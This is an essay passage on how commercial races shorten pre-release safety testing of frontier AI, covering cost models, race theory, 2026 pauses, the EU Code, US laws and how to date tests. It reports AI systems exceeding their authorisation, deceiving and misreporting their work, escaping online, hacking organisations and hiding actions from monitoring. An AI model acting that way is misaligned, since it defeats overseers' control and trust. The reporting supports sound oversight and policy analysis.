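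Delaying a release for more testing can cost a company revenue. Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that "continuous and overlapping" releases are part of staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. Each day of delay costs only a fraction of that, because customers keep paying for the old model. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of the company's infrastructure costs stay the same however much customers use its models. Still, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so a few extra weeks of testing would not have threatened its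 survival.

Testing also competes with other work for computing power. Anthropic calls its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors it has to divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, and testing probably got only part of that. Some testers who spoke to Axios complained about the cost of large tests, but the 6% figure doesn't show that a shortage of computing power cut any particular test short.

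Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Mint in late 2024 that, without hard constraints, a company under this pressure can easily persuade itself that it has to cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race. Logan Graham, who ran the Anthropic team that tests for catastrophic risks, said he had never felt a conflict between the company's finances and its safety promises. But his team was about to judge whether a new model was close to the next risk level in Anthropic's policy, and some of the safeguards for that level weren't ready. If the team had put the model at that level, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch. Graham may well have ignored this, but a delay would have been much more expensive for Anthropic than releasing on schedule.

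### Fixed dates, late changes and dependent testers

If a company sets the launch date before it has test results, a surprising result can create a scheduling problem, as could have happened with GPT-4o. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. By then the developer has presumably planned its announcement and prepared its customers, and giving evaluators another week may mean delaying the launch.

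Late changes use up the days left before release, since a fix for one fault can make another worse. OpenAI had reduced "laziness" in GPT-6.1 Astra, the tendency to slacken when a task gets hard. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to weigh that persistence against the risk of the model taking unauthorised actions. Close to a launch, a developer will be tempted to treat such a change as too small to need new tests.

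Outside evaluators can object, but they depend on the developer for access to its next model. METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it receives access to unreleased models and computing power it doesn't fully pay for. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Lawrence Chan made a similar complaint to Axios.

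None of this proves that an evaluator has softened a finding. SecureBio publicly reported that it got less time with GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI had agreed to. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Evaluators do publish embarrassing results, but they may be more reluctant to complain about short testing time, because the developer decides how much they get in the future. Outsiders can't count the complaints that evaluators keep to themselves.

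### Choosing how long to test

A small calculation can show how these costs affect a company's choice. Suppose a new model has a dangerous problem that takes 60 days to find on average, as in the earlier detection formula. After T days of testing, the chance of having missed it is e^(−T/60). Each day of delay costs the company c, and a missed problem costs it H. The company chooses T to minimise

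cT + He^(−T/60)

Another day of testing is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than c. The company should therefore stop when the two are equal:

c = (H/60)e^(−T/60), which gives T = 60·ln(H/60c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If H is less than 60c, the formula gives a negative number and the best T is zero.

For illustration, let c be $20 million, about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter, and let H be $20 billion. The second row of the table assumes the company bears only a tenth of the loss. The third row also doubles the cost of delay, as might happen if a rival were about to launch. The last row keeps that higher cost but assumes the team searches four times as fast.

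| Loss the company bears | Cost of a day's delay | Average time to find the problem | Best length of test | Chance of finding the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 60 days | 169 days | 94% |
| $2 billion | $20 million | 60 days | 31 days | 40% |
| $2 billion | $40 million | 60 days | 0 days | 0% |
| $2 billion | $40 million | 15 days | 18 days | 70% |

The company in the second row reduces its own expected costs by about $1.7 billion by stopping after 31 days instead of 169, but this raises everyone else's expected losses by about $9.7 billion. In the third row, the first day of testing would cost $40 million and reduce the company's expected loss by only about $33 million. Faster testing makes a short test worthwhile again, so OpenAI's investment in automated tests could improve safety even if it shortens the schedule.

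The model is greatly simplified. It assumes that the problem exists. If the chance of that is only 20%, the best test length in the first row falls from 169 days to 72. It also assumes that every day of testing delays the launch, although a company can run many tests during training. The loss H is very hard to estimate and depends on whether the company can undo the harm. The model leaves out harm from internal use of the AI during the tests. It also treats c, the cost of a delay, as fixed, although it depends heavily on what rivals do.

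### What theorists have found about races

The best-known formal model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

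A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, as long as the victory is safe, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If it chose a higher level, the second team would prefer to take more risk and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. Below the cap, a smaller lead means a lower safety level. Extra teams usually add to the danger, partly because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

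More information can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have full enmity and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 1/2. If each knows both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/3. Full information therefore reduces safety when the lead is less than 1/2, which happens three times in four, and increases it when the lead is larger. At lower levels of enmity, teams that know each other's capabilities can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

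The result about leads still seems relevant, although real AI companies release many models and no launch has settled the race for good. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks a "substantial" delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The companies can also judge from benchmark scores and launch posts how close they are. Rivals would learn much less about a model's abilities from the published dates of its safety tests, although they would know from a test announced in advance that a launch is coming.

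*To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team can work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners is faster and cheaper but risks a disaster that wipes out the team's gains. Over time, teams copy whatever has worked well for others. When somebody can win the race fairly soon, the outcome depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is high, teams choose safety without any rules, because reckless teams lose too often. If it is low, they cut corners, and social welfare in the model is higher as a result because the benefits arrive sooner. Teams cut corners when everyone would be better off if they didn't only if the risk is between these levels. In long races, encouraging risk-taking can sometimes raise welfare. These results are difficult to apply to AI because companies and their critics disagree about how large the risk is.

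A later paper by Han and co-authors, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), compares punishing unsafe teams with rewarding safe ones. Punishment can hold back useful work where the risk is low, a problem that rewards avoid in several of the paper's scenarios. In their *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), teams can choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and signatories who break it face punishment. This encourages safety without penalising teams that never promised it, but only if somebody can detect a broken pledge. A promise to finish testing before release would therefore need evidence of when the testing happened.

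In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support tools for slowing all frontier AI development if that becomes necessary.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading companies' safety policies allow for competitive pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

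OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that might escape or sabotage research adds a new danger whatever the first one does. And if several companies each promise only to stay somewhat safer than the least careful company, that company sets the standard for all of them. The clause covers safeguards, not the length of tests, but a company that needs only weaker safeguards also has less to test before launch.

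Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Askayo (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* that Anthropic also expects some future protections may be difficult or impossible without industry-wide collective action.

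This condition closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It probably describes what Anthropic would do more accurately than the old pledge did. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and outsiders would most want a firm promise when the race is close.

Companies also loosen promises for reasons other than competition. In 2023, Anthropic committed to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. It had not fully met that commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

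In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose almost the opposite of OpenAI's clause. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. The first developer would then fall much less far behind its competitors. But Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

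### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies slowed down several times in 2026 despite these pressures.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What came before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach in July |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and other work in which they use tools | Until 1 October | A model in training got online on 20 September |
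| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a replacement 50 days later | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to the company |

OpenAI paused training twice in response to incidents. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* links the summer pause to the Hugging Face breach and reports that OpenAI used it to strengthen security, isolation and monitoring. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training.

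The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October, is better evidence that a safety test can stop a launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. A different model got online on 20 September, so OpenAI was acting on test results, not on that incident.

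OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the cancellation. A business that hands long tasks to an AI agent would soon notice if the agent exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Most customers will never see rare, catastrophic faults, so they give a company much less reason to look for them. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which made the cancellation less costly.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. It is unclear how much better the new model was than GPT-6.1, which it replaced. In the system card passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which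 GPT-6.1 had fallen short, and OpenAI may have improved on it there, but a comparison with GPT-6 can't show whether it did.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety work didn't progress enough. This gives staff more time for security and alignment work but doesn't lengthen the tests of any finished model. Anthropic's other delays relate more directly to testing. The company held one model back from full internal use and postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called such delays "costly".

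Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It still believes that something was moved, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution, though they evidently did not punish the six-week delay.

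Reputation and the threat of lawsuits also give companies reasons to test for longer. Amodei argues in the second part of his essay that companies copy each other's safety practices once job candidates start choosing employers based on those practices. Anthropic has warned investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the earlier calculation, liability increases the share of the loss that the company bears. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and thezvi, who considers liability vital, doubts that it is enough on its own. Reputation is also partly shared. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and new regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors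 include possible harms from runaway AI*. Careful companies therefore bear some of the damage that would otherwise fall on a careless rival.

These incentives existed before 2026, and so did delays. The Russian news site Rambler reported that Sam Altman postponed an open OpenAI model in July 2025 for more safety checks because the company could not take it back once people had downloaded it. The main change in 2026 was the evidence of danger. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei gave the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so it probably contributed to Anthropic's delay, even though that delay followed no particular incident.

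The incidents seem to have convinced the companies that a missed problem could do more damage than they had thought, while the reward for launching first stayed much the same. If so, the companies may become less cautious once the incidents are no longer recent. If a company postponed a profitable model after a year without incidents, that would be much better evidence of a lasting change. So would longer access for outside evaluators, but they had not received it by September 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra after its summer pause, SecureBio still got only four working days to test it.

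## What laws, codes and pledges require about timing

No American law governed testing time when OpenAI gave SecureBio four working days with GPT-6 Astra. California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier models to take effect, requires developers to publish safety information but doesn't set how long they must test. The European Union's voluntary code comes closer to setting a fixed period.

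A duty to test is different from a duty to publish, because a developer can meet a publishing deadline with a report on rushed tests.

| Instrument | Must testing come before release? | For how long? | When is a report due? | Who can check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, supports the AI Act) | Yes, before the model goes on the EU market | "Appropriate" time, for example at least 20 business days | By the same date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The EU's AI Office |
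| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | As the developer's own framework provides | No minimum | Before or at deployment | The state's Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The decision to deploy must include a review of safeguards | No minimum | The developer must publish its approach to risk | The Department of Financial Services, which can issue regulations |
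| Illinois's SB 315 | As the developer's own safety plan provides | No minimum | The developer must publish information on its safety practices | Independent auditors, from January 2028 |
| Seoul commitments (2024, voluntary) | Yes, by promise | No figure | No deadline | No enforcement body |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Government access is optional | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None | Federal agencies, if the developer lets them in |
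| White House Accord (September 2026, voluntary) | No rule on the order | No figure | None | An outside assessor and a committee of the company's board |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply another way. The safety chapter's drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

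The Code requires a developer to do three things before placing a model on the market: identify its systemic risks, analyse them with tests and other evidence, and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and start again. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies. It must also have its general safety framework approved internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

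"The market" here means the EU market. A company that launched a model in the United States in March and in Europe in April could finish its assessment between the two launches and still comply.

Developers must send the safety report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the full report, including the test results, may arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer must still immediately send an interim report that justifies the release and explains how it made the decision. It must also have already finished the assessment, so the extra time is only for writing up the tests.

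The AI Office could use the full report to answer many of the questions that outsiders can't. The report must describe the model versions on offer, the access and resources that each testing team received, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code sets no deadline for the summary, so a public dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro could happen again even if the AI Office had the full report.

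Under the Code, a developer that deliberately updates a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for safety must complete a new assessment before releasing the update. New tools or further training could have that effect. A patch that only strengthens the safeguards presumably would not, so the Code probably won't delay most security fixes.

### What the 20 business days cover

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires developers to give their own testing teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and test methods. Appendix 3.5 extends the same standard to outside evaluators.

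The 20 business days are strongly suggested but are not a fixed minimum. A developer can argue that a particular test needs less time, for instance because the evaluator is reusing a method that already works. It is also unclear whether the evaluator must have access to the model for all 20 days. A developer might count two weeks of preparation, one week of testing and one week of analysis as 20 business days.

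In the earlier table, the five dated windows that opened after GPT-5's launch ran from 3 to 9 working days. All five were for models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both signed the Code in 2025. These short windows don't prove a breach, because the developers' own teams or other evaluators may have had longer. But if most outside evaluators get about a week, the companies are treating the testing time in the Code's example as an exception.

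Developers don't need an outside evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Such a model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different risks. Developers can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if they searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as an early search, so a developer relying on this exception has to start looking at least a month before launch.

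Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for not specifying what "appropriate" access means. They suggest basic access for a minor update, deeper access for a significant jump in ability, and the deepest access for a step change or when the release decision depends on the results. Deeper access takes longer to use, so the most capable models would also get the longest tests.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

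For a large company, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. In the earlier illustration, each day's delay cost a developer about 11% of its daily revenue, so a four-week delay would cost about three days of revenue. On those figures, skipping four weeks of testing would be unprofitable if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were above roughly 28%. But the Commission would first have to decide that a shorter test was inappropriate, and the Code's wording would allow a developer to dispute that.

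### American state laws

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks. The final law doesn't require third-party audits, though earlier proposals would have, according to the law firm Steptoe.

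The duty to test depends largely on what each company has promised. A company whose framework commits it to four weeks of testing before every release would break the law by testing for only one week, but a one-week test would be hard to challenge if the framework promised only "appropriate" tests. This gives even a careful company a reason to keep its promises vague.

SB 53's duty to publish is much firmer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that this applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and that the report must state the model's release date. This requirement puts the release date on record, but not the dates of the tests.

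The deadline also makes the disputed timing of Grok 4.6's model card more important. If SB 53 covered that release and xAI had published no other transparency report, xAI would have broken the law by posting the card even a day late.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It could become more demanding than SB 53 because the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations. Transformer suggests the regulations could specify what companies put in their reports. A requirement to state when each test began and ended, and which version of the model was tested, would take developers little effort and settle many disputes.

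Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate. They can look for evidence that testing finished before release if the plan promises this, but they may have nothing to check on timing if the plan doesn't mention it.

### What the rules require before internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in nearly identical wording, require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Staff can therefore start using a model on a small scale before that review. Neither law sets a waiting period or a minimum standard for the review.

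Under SB 53, the largest developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. On a three-month schedule, staff could use a new model for nearly three months before the state received a summary covering it. According to Transformer, a single adviser reviews the summaries, and the state can't compel a company to act on them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but legislators dropped that provision after companies objected.

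The European code covers internal use in principle, because its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. A developer should continue developing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. But it need only complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market. Until then, it can run lighter, often automated tests at points it chooses, such as a new stage of training or a change in who has access. The eventual report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. If staff use a model for months before release, that description may arrive long after the risk began.

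### Voluntary pledges and standards

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The commitments called for public transparency but set no deadline for reporting test results, which helps explain how Google could publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro report weeks after release and still maintain that it had honored them.

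AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. Like the EU Code, it doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. It could still save time, because a developer and an evaluator that both accept the standard have fewer terms to negotiate, and saving even a day would help in a one-week window.

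Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four commitments as internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to oversee those controls, independent outside assessments, and a board committee to receive the findings. None of them specifies when testing must happen. A company could meet the commitment to outside assessments with a yearly review of its practices, without having any particular model assessed before release.

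The pact's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four measures. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish safety standards.

The signatories could still use those meetings to agree on a common minimum period for testing, so that none of them would lose ground to the others by observing it. But an agreement to release products more slowly could break competition law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, and it is uncertain whether the Accord protects such agreements.

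### Testing by the US government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary system for testing models with advanced cyber abilities before release (Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

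The period therefore ends before the first limited release, not the public launch. If a developer plans to give trusted partners a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, government access could begin as early as 30 January. But 30 days is a maximum, so access starting on 27 February would also fit within the order. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

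An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to a memo by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). If a problem takes 60 days to find on average, the earlier detection formula gives testers roughly a 21% chance of finding it in 14 days, 39% in 30 and 78% in 90. The final limit of 30 days is much closer to what those officials wanted. Even so, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their launch schedules.

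The White House announced on 3 August that the testing system was final, but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the document on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because publishing them could help companies train for them, but secrecy about the length of the tests or the number of models the government has tested is harder to justify.

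US CAISI, which tested several of the models in the earlier table, now has a less certain role. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The executive order does not mention the center, but it requires agencies to consult the Commerce Department, which includes the center.

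CAISSI can still publish guidance. On 16 October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume training, tests or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Leaders would therefore make a decision about safety well before public release.

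### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would at first have developers volunteer their most capable models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before it could be offered in the United States, even if it was foreign or freely downloadable.

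Fortune (2026) reported the period as "at least 30 days", but Hassabis's wording would let a developer take part by submitting a model three days before launch. The later requirement to pass the tests matters more than the length of the period, because a developer that submitted a model too late for the tests to finish would have to postpone its release.

Hassabis wanted his proposed watchdog running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar plan. Amodei would go further and give a federal agency the power, from the start, to block releases (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus, who has called since 2023 for testing before release, welcomed Hassabis's proposal but wants testing to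 be mandatory, independent and transparent (Marcus, *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*).

### Should the law set a minimum number of days?

If tests had a fixed minimum length, an outsider would need only the date a test began and the release date to check whether it was long enough. Under the Code, the outsider has to judge what length was appropriate for the particular risk and method, usually without seeing the evidence.

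A legal minimum would also treat competitors equally, because it would delay them all. It would put evaluators in a stronger position, and SecureBio would not have had to negotiate for its time with GPT-6 Astra.

The main objection is that a developer could satisfy the rule without allowing much testing, for instance by giving a month of access with tight traffic limits. A minimum can also become the standard period, so a company that might have allowed six weeks allows only four. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can interfere with launch schedules. These burdens are easier to justify for a major new model than for a small update.

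A rule requiring a 20-day wait before every change is harder to apply to urgent repairs. It would have blocked OpenAI's first quick fix for the flattering GPT-4o update, and might have blocked the return to the old version unless it exempted versions already tested. If a flaw let users obtain weapon instructions, waiting could do more harm than the new tests would prevent.

Restarting the clock after every change would tempt developers to leave small faults unfixed, as it would with annawang's waiting period for internal use. But if no change restarted it, a developer could submit an early checkpoint, improve it for four weeks and release a model that no outsider has tested.

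A reader of Marcus's article warns that developers who know the tests in advance could train their models to recognise them, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests. This is a good reason to keep some test questions secret and change them often, but it isn't an argument against a fixed number of days.

The objections to a minimum testing period are mostly reasons to limit it. A workable rule could apply only to models substantially more capable than the developer's previous ones, with the period starting when evaluators receive adequate access to a nearly final version. Evaluators would repeat the most important tests on the version to be released. Developers could make urgent safety repairs immediately if they reported them and tested them afterwards. The Code's 20 business days is a reasonable starting point for the length of the period.

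## What an outsider can check from public records

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's records, but journalists, customers and most researchers have to rely on what companies and evaluators publish. From those publications, they can often establish that some testing came before a release, and sometimes how long it lasted, but rarely that the version tested is the one people are using.

### How to date a test

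An outsider can date a test in five steps:

1. Fix the date of public release. Start with the launch post, then check it against the company's list of API models, developers' logs of their own requests, and archived web pages.
2. Collect the test dates from the system card and from outside evaluators' reports. Note whether each date marks access, testing or publication.
3. Compare saved copies of these documents to see what has changed since launch.
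4. Look for a second account from somebody with their own knowledge of the event.
5. Grade each claim separately, because the order of events may be well supported when the length of the testing is not.

Each kind of record can mislead. A launch post gives the date of the announcement, but GPT-4.1 was available under a codename for two weeks before it was announced. A model may appear in an API list before most customers can use it. A developer's log is better evidence, because a successful request shows that at least one customer could use the model that day. An archived copy shows that a page existed by a certain time, but the page may be much older.

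Dates on files are even weaker evidence. A company can post a system card a week after launch and still print the launch date on it. The creation date in a PDF normally comes from the clock of the computer that made the file, and anyone can edit that date. The date a website gives for a file may change when the company uploads the same file again.

Companies also revise cards without changing the web address. In May 2025, Google renamed the model that its Gemini 2.5 Pro card had called "Preview" and gave that name to a newer version. Anyone quoting the "Preview" results from the April card could therefore attribute them to the wrong model. Google explained the change in a footnote, but if a company revises a card without notice, an outsider can detect the change only by comparing the card with an earlier saved copy. The change log in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card helps, but OpenAI decides what to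 list there.

A second account may be less independent than it looks. A news story that repeats a launch post adds no new evidence. An evaluator has its own knowledge, but may need the developer's permission to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR disclosed this, and there is no sign that OpenAI removed any dates, but such an arrangement would let a company remove them.

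| Grade | When to use it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed by a second party | Somebody with their own knowledge gives the same date or order | SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 |
| Stated by the company only | Nobody outside the company can vouch for it | Google's statement that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release |
| Contradicted | Another source gives an account that can't also be true | The launch-day date on xAI's card for Grok 4.6 |
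| Unknown | Nobody gives the date or order | The length of Apollo Research's work on o3 |

A claim graded "contradicted" may still be true, since the other source may be wrong. It helps to check whether the two sources are counting the same thing before using this grade. For example, OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 may describe the same period.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, describes a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, held at the US government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 government-approved organisations.

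OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. A business site is a weak source for such an important date, but 9 July fits OpenAI's June promise of a general release "in the coming weeks". A developer's log or an early archived copy of the launch post could confirm it.

METR dates its report 26 June, so the tests it describes had ended by then, and probably some days earlier, because OpenAI needed time to review the text. METR therefore did this work before the public release and almost certainly before the preview. SecureBio also says it did its main assessment before deployment, on a "representative launch candidate".

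| Claim about GPT-5.6 Sol | Grade | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR tested it before public release | Confirmed by METR | The dates testing began and ended |
| SecureBio tested its biology abilities before release | Confirmed by SecureBio | The dates and length of the work |
| OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking its own safeguards | Company only | The dates, and the versions it attacked |
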